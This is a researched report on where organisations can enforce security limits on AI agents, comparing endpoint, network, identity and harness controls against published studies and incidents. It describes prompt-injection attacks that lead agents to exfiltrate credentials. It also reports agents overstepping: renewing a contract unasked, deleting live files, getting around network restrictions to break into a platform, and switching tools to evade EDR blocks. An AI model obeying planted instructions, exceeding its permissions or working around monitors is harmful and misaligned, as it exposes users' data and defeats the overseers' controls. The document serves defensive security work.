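# Where to place security controls for AI agents: endpoint, network proxy or identity system

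## What an AI agent does and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or calling online services, to complete a task. Companies use agents to write software, process invoices and handle customer cases. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools. That software, which most people in the field now call the harness, gives the model its instructions, passes on the actions the model requests and returns the results.

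An organisation that runs AI agents has to decide where to enforce limits on them: on the machine where the agent runs, on the network path, in the identity and permission system, or inside the agent's own software. It also has to decide whether its existing security tools can enforce those limits or whether it needs products made for agents. The location has to be decided first, because a tool can stop only the actions that pass through the point where it operates.

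### One request, from instruction to effect

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide from a company that sells agents to businesses, describes a developer asking a coding agent to fix a bug in the parser of a private code repository. The agent is allowed to read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change that someone else has to accept. It is not allowed to put code into production.

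The harness first receives the developer's sentence and combines it with standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. It then sends all of this to the model, which often runs on a provider's servers rather than the developer's laptop. The model replies in text, which may include a tool call (a structured request to perform an action), but the reply itself changes nothing outside the model.

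Many agents write their tool calls in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and it has since become the de facto standard. An MCP call contains the name of a tool and its arguments. The sample call in the current specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), names a weather tool and gives "New York" as the location. A client on the agent's side sends the call to a server, the server does the work, and the client returns the result to the model. The specification recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a call, but it doesn't prescribe how to ask them. MCP calls are in a readable format that a security control can inspect, but the control itself has to come from somewhere else.

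In the parser case, the model will probably ask early on for a shell command that runs the tests. The harness then starts a process on the endpoint, meaning the laptop, server or container where it runs. This one tool call causes many operations. The test program reads files, launches other programs and perhaps opens network connections, but the tool call contains only the command line. Later, to open the pull request, the agent's software connects to the code-hosting service and presents a credential, typically a token that proves the right to act under some account. The service checks what the token permits and creates the pull request. The harness adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model picks its next action, and the cycle repeats. Some tasks run for hundreds of such steps without anyone reviewing them.

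A control can interrupt this path at four places. The harness can check a tool call before acting on it. On the machine, a sandbox limits which files, processes and addresses a program can reach, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches for signs of attack. On the network, an egress proxy allows or refuses destinations for outgoing traffic, while a tool gateway inspects each tool call and allows or refuses it. The identity system decides which credentials the agent gets and what they permit, and the target service checks them when it receives a request.

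| Place | What a control there can judge | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's software | Each tool call, with the session context: what the user asked for and what the agent has read and done so far | Whatever a permitted command does after it starts |
| Machine | Files, processes and connections on that machine | What a remote service does on request |
| Network | Destinations; at a tool gateway, also the tool's name and arguments | Local changes, and traffic that takes another route |
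| Identity system | Who is acting, on whose behalf, with which rights | Why the holder of a valid right is using it |

The places where an organisation can add controls depend on who operates the harness and the machine. Where there is a choice, OpenAI advises putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, the payment system would enforce the payment threshold, and the repository would block an unsafe merge.

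### Valid credentials, familiar programs, unwanted actions

Much existing security practice relies on the assumption that if the account is genuine and the company installed the program, somebody probably wanted the action. This works fairly well for conventional software, which follows paths its developers laid down, and for employees, who tend to ask when something looks odd. It fails for agents, because the same program under the same account can take both actions the user wanted and actions nobody wanted.

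OpenAI's guide illustrates this with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, so every technical check passes. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody assigned the agent to do.

Valenzuela's *The Agent Identity Problem* describes a nastier version. A user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's contract. The document contains hidden instructions to collect every credential in the agent's context, post them to a web address and keep quiet about it. The agent obeys, and the user receives a clean summary. The identity, device and source address are all as expected. Valenzuela works for the security vendor Arctic Wolf and presents this as a staged demonstration, so it is evidence that the attack can work,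 but not of how often it does.

The general weakness predates today's agents. In its 2020 zero trust guidance, SP 800-207, NIST warned that someone with valid credentials may still get at whatever the account can reach, and that an attacker might trick a software agent into acting on the attacker's behalf. Users make the problem worse by letting agents use their own logins. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which has a stake in the matter because it writes identity standards, told NIST that this habit is the most pressing threat to agent systems today, ahead of any novel exploit. A service that receives an employee's password from an agent cannot tell the agent from the employee.

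The hidden text in the contract is an example of prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a document, web page or tool result for an instruction. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) explain in *KAIROS* that this works because everything an agent takes in enters the same context as the user's instructions, and the model does not reliably tell instructions from data. They call the result a confused deputy, a program that stays within the authority it was given while serving someone else. Among the attacks they list, content in a code repository led a coding assistant to leak private login keys, and calendar invitations turned assistants against their users. Several of the attacks needed no software flaw.

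Agents also do damage without an attacker. NIST's request lists as a separate risk that an uncompromised model may still threaten a system by pursuing its objective in a way nobody intended. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a September 2026 case in which a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. A test folder contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point elsewhere. The agent's cleanup followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. This account rests on one Reddit post, which has since been deleted. TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* describes a data leak with a firmer source, NordLayer, though as a security vendor it has a commercial interest in the story. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a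 file containing an access token, which also held production passwords. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

In a larger case, in July 2026, some 700 OpenAI agents got around their network restrictions during a security test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the Tom's Guide article *AI agents are going rogue*. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases without an attacker. Cyera sells agent security, and its count of known cases can't be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without incident.

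The two causes call for partly different controls. A filter that scans incoming documents for planted instructions would not have helped the developer with the junctions. A sandbox that made the live files read-only would have prevented the deletion, even if a planted instruction had ordered it. Limits on effects cover both causes, which is a reason to decide on those limits first. They also determine the blast radius, the harm an agent could still do within the enforced limits.

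### Three requirements for an enforcement point

An enforcement point is the place where something allows or stops an action. Since the 1970s, computer security has had a standard for judging one, called the "reference monitor", which is still in the US catalogue of security controls. Control *AC-25*, as reproduced by CSF Tools, requires the mechanism to be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". This means that nobody it controls can alter it, it checks every action, and it is simple enough to verify. Every control in the following sections is measured against these three requirements.

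Of the three requirements, seeing every action is the hardest to meet for agents, because they are good at finding another way. In a second incident in the TechRadar article, a company's MCP connection kept an assistant out of its internal documentation. The employee asked whether an ordinary access token for the same system would work instead, and it did, even though the MCP control was working correctly. *Causality Laundering* (2026) argues that an MCP proxy can meet all three requirements. The argument holds under its stated condition that no other path to the tools exists, but an agent with a shell and an open internet connection has other paths. Hempel and colleagues raise the same objection to any tool-level monitor, which can see the actions an agent declares but not what happens inside a script that the agent writes and runs.

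They propose running the agent in a small virtual machine and putting the monitor on the host, where tool calls, shell commands and custom scripts all appear as the same kinds of file or network operations. This meets the completeness requirement as long as the virtual machine has no other exits and the agent cannot break out of it, both of which the design assumes. It also protects the monitor from tampering, since the monitor sits where the agent cannot write. A check inside the harness is more vulnerable, because the agent can change the harness's rules if they are kept in a file that its own commands can edit.

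Controls that otherwise look alike can differ in how simple they are, and simpler ones are easier to check. A list of permitted addresses is short enough to read through. *Agenra* (2026) goes further and checks tool calls with a core whose functions have machine-checked proofs, although the compiler still has to be trusted. A language model that judges whether an action looks safe is much harder to check, because no test can cover everything it might read.

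### Writing a rule and enforcing it

A rule is often stored in one system and enforced in another. NIST's zero trust model, which holds that no request should be trusted merely because of where it comes from, separates the two. A policy engine decides whether a subject may access a resource, using the organisation's written policy and information such as the state of the requesting device. A policy administrator carries out the decision by issuing a session credential or telling the policy enforcement point to allow or block the connection. The policy enforcement point enables, monitors and ends the connection. NIST compares this to an airport, where a checkpoint screens passengers and everyone beyond it is trusted. The checkpoint can't control what passengers do after they pass it, so NIST wants the trusted area behind each enforcement point to be as small as possible.

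A common mistake with agents is to treat a written rule as if it were enforced. An instruction such as "never merge your own changes" has no enforcement point behind it, so the model may or may not follow it. The same rule as a repository setting does have one. Similarly, a central console where an administrator writes policy for all agents is only as effective as the gates that receive the policy. Enforcement also has limits, as *Agenra* explains. A monitor cannot enforce a rule that its owners forgot to write, and if a compromised directory returns a wrong address, the monitor will apply its rule to that address.

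### Fixed rules and semantic checks

A fixed rule, such as an address list or a payment limit, always gives the same answer for the same action. A semantic check uses judgement, usually another model's, to decide whether an action fits the task and its context. According to *Tether* (2026), many harnesses in production already have a second model review commands before they run.

Fixed rules work poorly when a harmless action looks the same as the first step of an attack. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that sets up a repository by following a guide on the web. The guide tells it to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a change to the code's history. Blocking all such hooks would break legitimate projects, but allowing them all would let in some malicious ones. KAIROS therefore keeps the hook in a temporary copy and lets the agent continue. When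 the hook runs and tries to send out a private key, a fixed rule blocks the transfer, and a model then discards the hook based on that evidence.

KAIROS, which combines a written policy with a semantic check, was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injected instructions among ordinary tasks. Attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against an undefended agent and 2.7% of the time against one behind KAIROS. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without it. A strict version, which refused everything the written policy could not approve, stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. In this experiment, the semantic check let the agent complete more ordinary tasks but added no measurable protection. The result comes from the system's own designers, and it covers agents that follow injected instructions but do not also disguise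 the data they handle.

The order of the fixed policy and the model's review matters too. *AgentBouncer* (2026) also applies a preset profile first, then has a model judge whether each remaining access is necessary and safe. The model may read text written by an attacker, so it is itself a target for injection. Hempel and colleagues therefore let it decide only what the fixed policy leaves open. OpenAI likewise says a model's review should not be the only protection against effects that must never happen automatically.

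### Who argues for which answer

NIST received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026 after asking for advice on agent security. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) sorted them for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. Commenters' positions on where to place controls tend to match the products they sell. Okta, which sells identity management, wants agents to have their own identities. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues for virtual machines over containers, because containers share the host's kernel. CrowdStrike, known for endpoint software, is among several firms that want at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. Valenzuela would put a proxy between agents and their tools. Commercial interest doesn't make these arguments wrong, and the last two proposals are compatible with almost any of the others.

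The most common position in the comments, supported by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to extend NIST's existing guidance documents to cover agents. That does not show that existing firewalls or EDR products can be extended too. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), NIST's own reading of the comments, found wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Vendors of existing tools and vendors of agent-specific products can both cite that finding.

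## Listing the agents and finding which layers you control

A company can limit only the agents it knows about, so the work starts with a list. OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs includes each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The company's list also needs the destinations to which each agent can send data, so that staff can write sensible egress rules, and the credentials the agent holds, so that they know which token to revoke in an emergency.

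It isn't obvious what counts as one agent. Microsoft Defender, which can build part of this list automatically, counts each combination of user, device and agent type, so one person running Claude Code in 15 project folders on a laptop appears as a single entry. That is fine for counting, but it can hide differences in what the agent can do. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that many agents also read their MCP settings from files inside a project, so the same program could have a database tool in one folder and none in the next.

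Tools need their own record. OpenAI recommends listing each approved capability, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. An update may give a read-only connector a write action, which OpenAI recommends blocking until its owner has reviewed it.

### Finding agents nobody registered

The first list will almost certainly be incomplete. In a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year. Token Security, which sells agent security, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The locations of these agents are more useful. Respondents most often named internal automation and scripting environments (51%), where an inventory of installed products is weakest. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, which is a good reason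 to give every credential on the list an end date.

On the machine, a security team can look for installed products and running processes. Microsoft Defender's agent discovery, still in preview, recognises a fixed list of products, more than 20 according to Microsoft, including Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Desktop. For each agent, the inventory lists the process, device and user, any MCP servers it detects, and whether the agent approves its own actions automatically. Customers will need the more expensive Plan 2 licence, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026).

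A list of known products will miss custom agents. One of these can be a few dozen lines of Python with no installer, and Windows records it only as python.exe. The alternative is to look for behaviour typical of agents, such as keeping an encrypted connection open and running shell commands, but package installers do that too. Canale and Soulis tested this approach on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted non-AI services. A simple behavioural rule caught nine of the 12 agents but also flagged four harmless workloads, including those three.

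Canale and Soulis's own open-source tool, Agent Detector, also checks which services a program connects to. It reports a probable agent when a process both contacts a known model service and starts a shell, and it collects other evidence such as MCP settings. It caught each of the 12 agents in at least three of five runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. They warn that these figures overstate its accuracy, because they had corrected the tool after seeing some of the same cases and because they ran each scan within seconds of the agent starting.

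The tool normally scans once an hour, so it can miss activity between scans. Many model providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the tool has to look up the provider's name in Windows' cache of recent address lookups, where entries expire. In a separate test with four such providers, the agents' connections stayed open for six minutes, but the tool could not identify any of them after 295 seconds. An agent that connected only occasionally appeared in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. The tool missed three cases completely: a script that ran for five seconds, an agent inside Windows' built-in Linux virtual machine, and an agent that reached its model through an unknown relay, a server that passes requests on under its own name.

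A network proxy works continuously, so it can catch the five-second script if the script contacts a known model service. It is no more likely to catch the unknown relay, because it also depends on a catalogue of AI services, and it records nothing when the model runs locally. An ordinary proxy also can't distinguish an approved application from an unapproved script if both call the same provider. A preview feature in Microsoft's Global Secure Access service does identify the user, device and process behind an agent's traffic, but for local agents it needs a client on the device and has to decrypt the traffic, so it is partly an endpoint tool.

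The only trace some agents leave on company equipment is a permission. When an employee connects an online AI service to a work account, the service usually gets access through OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another without learning the user's password. The employee agrees to a list of permissions and the service receives a token. The Hacker News (2026) reports that at least one employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, had signed up for Context.ai's AI office software with a work account and chosen "Allow All", although Vercel itself was not a customer. An attacker then apparently used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. The chief executive of the security firm Polygraf AI told IT Brief New Zealand that the token let the attacker avoid multi-factor authentication.

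Identity vendors can search for these grants. Okta's *AI agent discovery in ISPM* describes a browser plug-in that records OAuth grants as employees make them, so that an administrator can revoke the access or register the agent. The plug-in works only in browsers that the company manages, and it misses coding agents that use a developer's existing login, because they need no new grant. Okta can also read lists of agents from some of the platforms where employees build them. Obsidian Security's *The AI Agents Your Security Tools Can’t See*, from another vendor, describes a further source of agents, the AI features that an administrator switches on inside software the company already uses, such as Copilot in Microsoft 365.

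Some agents run on endpoints, such as the coding agents on developers' laptops, although Okta (2026) has argued that agents operate in the application layer and not at the network, endpoint or device layer. Okta's own product offers early access to an inventory of endpoint agents imported from CrowdStrike. A company that wants a reasonably complete list of its agents has to combine searches of its endpoints, network and identity system.

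A home-made script that runs in a virtual machine and calls an unknown relay with a borrowed password could escape every search. Limits that apply to all programs still work on it. For example, a proxy that allows only approved destinations blocks the relay whether or not anyone knows that the agent exists.

When Agent Detector finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice and blocks nothing, because Canale and Soulis expect blocking to push people towards personal devices, which the company can't see at all. They also point out that hourly findings add up to a timeline of when a person works with an agent. In Europe, that makes the search a form of employee monitoring, which carries legal duties.

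### How far one agent can reach

OpenAI proposes three measures for deciding which agents on the list need attention first. The reachable surface covers which records and systems are open to the agent, what it can do with them, and where it can connect. The blast radius is the harm still possible within the enforced limits. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can cause before it needs another independent decision, such as a person's approval.

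OpenAI's example is an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Suppose the company has 40,000 cases on file, the agent's token can read all of them, and the agent can open web pages to look up product information. A staff member must approve each reply before it goes out.

The reachable surface is then 40,000 cases, the drafts, and any address on the web. Customers write the text of the cases, and one of them could plant an instruction there. The agent might then read other customers' cases and open a web page whose address contains their details. The approval step wouldn't prevent this, because staff approve drafts but not page requests. The maximum completed effect is therefore a leak of customer records that the company can't take back, and the blast radius is all 40,000 cases.

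Now suppose the company restricts the token to reading the current case and the agent to opening the company's own help pages. A planted instruction can then reach little more than the case its author wrote and any internal notes on it. The maximum completed effect shrinks to a misleading draft in a queue. The blast radius is slightly larger, because a tired reviewer might approve that draft, and the notes could go out with it. The approval step is the same in both versions, so the whole improvement comes from limiting what the agent can read and which pages it can open.

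### Who runs the agent

A company can make such changes only in the layers it controls. OpenAI's guide sorts deployments by who manages the agent and by where the harness runs, and these two groupings overlap.

An enterprise-managed agent runs on infrastructure that the company controls. The company manages the runtime, credentials and access rules, while a model provider processes the text sent to it. The company can place controls on the host, on the network and in the permission system. If it wrote the harness, it can also change the agent's code.

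A local harness, such as a coding agent on a developer's laptop, also lets the company control the host and the network. The code usually belongs to a vendor, so the company can control it only through the vendor's settings and any hooks, which are points where the company's own check can run before a tool call. Prompts, documents and tool results may still go to the model provider.

In a platform-managed deployment, the vendor runs both the harness and the machine it runs on. The company decides who may use the agent, which data and applications the agent may access, and when it needs approval. The company's endpoint tools have no agent process to monitor, and its proxy carries at most the employees' own connections to the vendor's website.

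SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* describes an attack that researchers at the security firm Radware devised against Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent. They hid instructions in an email. When a user asked the agent to go through their inbox, it collected private data and put it in the address of a web request, as in the customer-case example. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user's laptop nor the company's proxy could have blocked it. OpenAI fixed the flaw after Radware reported it.

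Criminals have stolen data through a vendor-hosted agent without manipulating the agent. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers obtained OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat agent, and used them between 8 and 18 August 2025 to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop. The IP addresses Google published belong to rented cloud servers and the Tor anonymity network, so this traffic would not normally have passed through a customer's laptops or proxy. The evidence was in Salesforce's own logs, which survived even though the attackers deleted their query jobs. Customers could still control how much the Drift token was allowed to read and how long a session could last.

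A hybrid deployment returns control of some layers to the customer. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an option that keeps the agent loop on Anthropic's servers but runs the tools in a sandbox the customer controls. The customer can then apply its own network rules and logging to everything that happens in the sandbox. It can also connect the agent to private MCP servers through a small gateway it runs. Anthropic still controls the loop and the context, so whatever a tool returns to the model leaves the customer's network.

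The table shows where the company itself can add a control. A remote harness that the company runs on its own servers belongs in the first row.

| Deployment | Host | Network | Agent's code | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise-managed | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company wrote the harness | Yes |
| Vendor's harness on a company device | Yes | Yes, if traffic must pass the company's proxy | Settings and hooks | Yes |
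| Hybrid: vendor's loop, company's sandbox | Sandbox only | Traffic from the sandbox and through the company's gateway | Vendor's settings | Yes |
| Platform-managed | No | No | Vendor's settings | Yes |

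## Controls on the machine where the agent runs

A company that controls the machine can limit an agent there with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, a sandbox, or small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles every request for a file or a connection. The kernel programs can check each request and take earlier ones into account. Rules are more precise in a sandbox than in EDR, and most precise in the kernel, but a more precise rule isn't always harder to get around.

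### Detection software and its false alarms

Most company laptops already have endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, so many security teams start there. The software records program launches, file accesses and network connections, and applies rules that engineers wrote with human attackers in mind. Some rules block an action and others only log it.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* analyses a week of Windows data that the company's own EDR product collected in June 2026. By number of machines, 56.2% of the blocks that agents triggered came from rules against credential theft. In one example, a browser-automation add-on for Claude Code decrypted the browser's protected data, as password-stealing malware does. Sophos considers the add-on almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule was right to block it.

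In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official Python site with a built-in Windows utility that attackers also use. The EDR blocked the download. Codex tried several variations and then a different utility, which the EDR blocked too. Sophos notes that this kind of switching once distinguished a live intruder from a simple script.

So EDR stops some risky agent actions, whatever caused them. The Sophos data can't show how many harmful actions matched no rule, and the company calls its analysis a first pass. If security teams exempt a trusted coding agent from the credential rules, they stop the false alarms but also lose the protection when a planted instruction takes over that agent. Sophos expects to relax some rules and keep others that catch risky activity whoever starts it.

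Even correct alerts need someone to piece them together. Elastic, which also sells EDR, describes a developer's Mac with Claude Code installed. Elastic's software had raised alerts on the Mac since 20 July 2026, mostly about tunnelling and VPN programs or routine AI activity. Two separate investigations, one of a suspicious domain and one of linked alerts, together uncovered the serious activity, including credentials leaving the machine and a program that started automatically.

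### What a record of system calls leaves out

Programs use system calls to request files and network connections from the kernel. If an agent opens a customer list and then connects to an outside server, the system calls show the process, the file name and the server's address. They don't show whether the user wanted to send the list to the company's mailing service or a web page told the agent to send it to a stranger.

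*ADR* (2026) describes the same gap in EDR, which records that an agent wrote a file but not the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning or the MCP tools involved. The number of events also makes monitoring harder. In an example from the security vendor Sysdig, a developer saw one response from a coding agent while the kernel launched 64 programs.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) joins the two kinds of record. It captures the agent's exchanges with its model on the machine, at a point where the text is not encrypted, and collects kernel events from the agent and every program it starts. It links them by process ancestry, timing and matching text such as file names. A second model then reads the combined trace.

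In one test, a project's README file sent the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent posted the machine's account file to an outside server. AgentSight, a monitoring tool, reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model identified the attack. AgentSight only observes, so it didn't stop the agent from sending the file. It slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. A single test doesn't show how many attacks it would miss.

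*ADR* gets the missing context from the conversation files that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code store on the machine. This is simpler, but it depends on each vendor's file format, and a compromised agent that can write to those files could falsify them.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why some attacks can't show up in system calls. An instruction planted in a tool's response is well-formed data, so it breaks no rule about files or connections. Neither does an agent writing a file based on a stored memory that an attacker has altered. The paper also proposes a new operating-system layer for agents, but the explanation doesn't depend on it.

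### Sandboxes

An agent's intent matters less in a sandbox, because the agent can't send a file that the sandbox stops it from opening. The operating system applies the same limits to every program the agent starts, including scripts the agent wrote.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three versions of this kind of control. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every write, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox based on Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside it, the agent can read files and write in the project folder, but has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%.

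In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a ready-made prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. Claude followed it in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, meaning rules on outgoing traffic and a file boundary around the credentials. If a sandbox lets the agent read every file, only its network rules can stop the credentials from being sent out.

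Anthropic runs code from the Claude chat service on its own servers, in containers that last for one session. An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. Anthropic uses gVisor, which puts a second, smaller kernel between the program and the real one. In *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count 37 published vulnerabilities for the container software Docker over ten years, five of them severe, and one for gVisor. Researchers may have looked harder at Docker, so the ratio doesn't measure relative safety. Their own system, also called ClawLess, combines a kernel like gVisor with checks on individual system calls, but Lu and colleagues report no tests of it.

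A virtual machine, which has its own kernel, provides the strongest separation on a laptop. Anthropic chose one for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because most office workers can't judge whether a shell command is safe. The virtual machine contains only the folder the user selects, and the user's credentials stay outside it. A folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Blocking deletion would have helped the developer whose agent followed folder links and deleted live files, provided the links couldn't lead out of the folder.

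This separation makes monitoring harder for security teams. Cowork appears as a single opaque process to an EDR product on the laptop. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring. A company could install monitoring inside virtual machines it builds itself, but it has less freedom to do so inside a vendor's sealed one.

Willison (2026), an independent developer, complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes well enough for anyone to know how far to trust them. A buyer should at least ask what the default file and network permissions are and who can grant exceptions.

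### Separate containers for MCP servers

A sandbox around the agent's commands may not cover its tools. Many MCP servers are programs that run on the same laptop, with the user's full rights. Anthropic moved these local servers out of Cowork's virtual machine, partly because some need to reach a database or another program on the laptop. It now treats them like any other software a user might install and leaves administrators to decide which to allow.

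*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) runs each server in its own container. A manifest file lists the kinds of access the server needs, much as a phone app lists its permissions. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders, web addresses and environment variables, and the container blocks all other access. The server's code needs no changes.

Writing thousands of manifests by hand would be slow, so Bühler and colleagues had a model generate them for 296 popular servers. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers for review, but 74% never replied. The 80.9% accuracy they report is therefore based on about 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable. In a separate check, the generated manifests exactly matched hand-written ones for 28 of 48 servers. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which are more likely to break a server than expose the laptop.

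They then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The container stopped nine of the attacks, one of them only in some forms, because they needed a file, command or address outside the approved list. It missed, for example, an attack in which a clock server's description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different tool. The payment tool was allowed to make payments, so no access limit applied. The container added up to about 400 milliseconds when a server started and less than one millisecond per operation afterwards, which a user would hardly notice.

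### Kernel checks that take history into account

eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the running Linux kernel. Linux Security Modules provide fixed points in the kernel where these programs can refuse an operation before it happens. Like a sandbox's limits, these checks also apply to scripts.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) first asked how many of the rules people give agents could be enforced by a kernel. Of the 2,116 statements they collected from the instruction files of 64 popular code projects, 64% were rules. A model sorted the statements, and people then reviewed a sample of 100.

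| Kind of rule | Example from a project | Share of 1,361 rules | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or style | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." | 17% | Instructions or a semantic check |
| Contents of a file | "Prefer const over let." | 38% | A program that inspects code |
| One operation | "Never push to main directly." | 29% | A kernel check |
| Order of events or flow of data | "Run the full test suite before committing." | 16% | A kernel check that keeps a history |

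Kernel checks therefore suit 45% of the rules. However, few rules are ready to use, because only 26.4% of those that could leave a trace on the system named the exact commands or paths. For the others, someone has to specify details such as which command runs "the full test suite" in a particular project.

ActPlane uses a model to fill in these details and write the rules in a small formal language. A rule can block an operation, end the process responsible, or just notify the agent. One rule lets the agent commit code only if the tests have passed since the last change.

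ActPlane can also track data crudely. When a process reads a protected file, ActPlane labels the process, along with any files it writes and programs it starts. A rule can then block outside connections from any process with the label. This comes closer to enforcing "the customer list must not leave" than a plain file rule does, but the label marks everything that may have touched the list, including processes that would not send it anywhere.

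Rules give more protection when someone loads them before the agent starts, because the agent can't change them. The agent can add stricter rules later, but Zheng and colleagues expect those to help only if the agent is trying to comply.

#### The 190 recorded runs

To test compliance, Zheng and colleagues picked 38 rules and made five recorded runs for each. Two runs obeyed the rule, and the other three broke it directly through a tool call, through a script, or inside a file that looked harmless. They compared ActPlane with a model that judged each tool call, a text filter on tool calls, and FIDES, a system that tracks data between tool calls. They also tested ActPlane without the explanations it normally gives the agent after a violation.

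A run counted as correct if the agent finished permitted work without interference, or went back to following the rules after breaking them. Another model judged the outcomes, and people checked some of them by hand.

| System | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected, of 114 | Permitted runs wrongly interrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judging each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text filter | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
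| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane's lead comes mostly from violations made through scripts and hidden commands. The three systems that inspect tool calls missed nearly all of these. All the systems performed about equally on direct violations. Two-thirds of the violations in this test were indirect, so the overall gap would shrink for an agent that mostly breaks rules directly.

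The table also understates how well ActPlane without explanations detected violations. It detected 75.4%, close to the full version's 77.2%, but the agent corrected itself after fewer than a third of those detections. The detection rate matters more if a security team only needs to stop an action, but the team needs the explanations if it also wants the agent to finish its work.

The full version interrupted 18 of the 76 permitted runs, which would quickly annoy developers. Overly broad rules caused 17 of these interruptions. Rewriting the rules in response to the missed violations raised detection to 94.7%, but Zheng and colleagues measured this on the same runs they had used for the corrections. New violations would probably be harder to detect.

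#### The 361 safety tasks

The second test used a public set of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, which ask an agent to do something harmful, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. Before each task, a model read the description and wrote the rules. The agent caused an unsafe outcome in 106 tasks without ActPlane and in 28 with it.

The descriptions often named the files or commands involved, which made useful rules easier to write. The rule-writer wouldn't have those details for an attack that arrives later in a web page. ActPlane also triggered on 16% of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely without it.

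The 28 remaining failures were of three kinds. Some consisted only of a harmful message, with no system operation to block. In others, the agent wrote harmful content into a file it was allowed to write. The rest took place inside another service, through a file upload or a database change that ActPlane's checks didn't cover. This last group matters a great deal for agents that work mainly through business applications, because controls on the local machine may detect only a permitted connection to the application.

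#### Speed and a stricter design

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's actions by 1.9% and a Linux kernel build by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements.

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger slowdowns for ActPlane on programs that did little except open and read files. The overhead was 33% to 61% in a virtual machine and 137% to 179% on a physical one. The paper's own system, also called ContractWarden, added 12% to 13% in the virtual machine and 36% to 62% on the physical one. A coding agent spends much of its time waiting for a model, so the lower ActPlane figures are a better guide to its overhead. An agent that searches millions of small files could come closer to the higher ones.

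ContractWarden lets a person make the final decision about each listed file or folder. The person can allow access, refuse it, or let the agent read the file while cutting off network access for every process the data may have reached. The process waits until the kernel has loaded these choices. Cui and colleagues ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and ContractWarden passed all 570 runs.

The tests were designed around ContractWarden's own goals, so its perfect score is less surprising. ActPlane passed nine of the 19 tests, with one attempt at each. One reason it failed others was that it checks new connections but not each later transmission of data, so its restriction could come too late.

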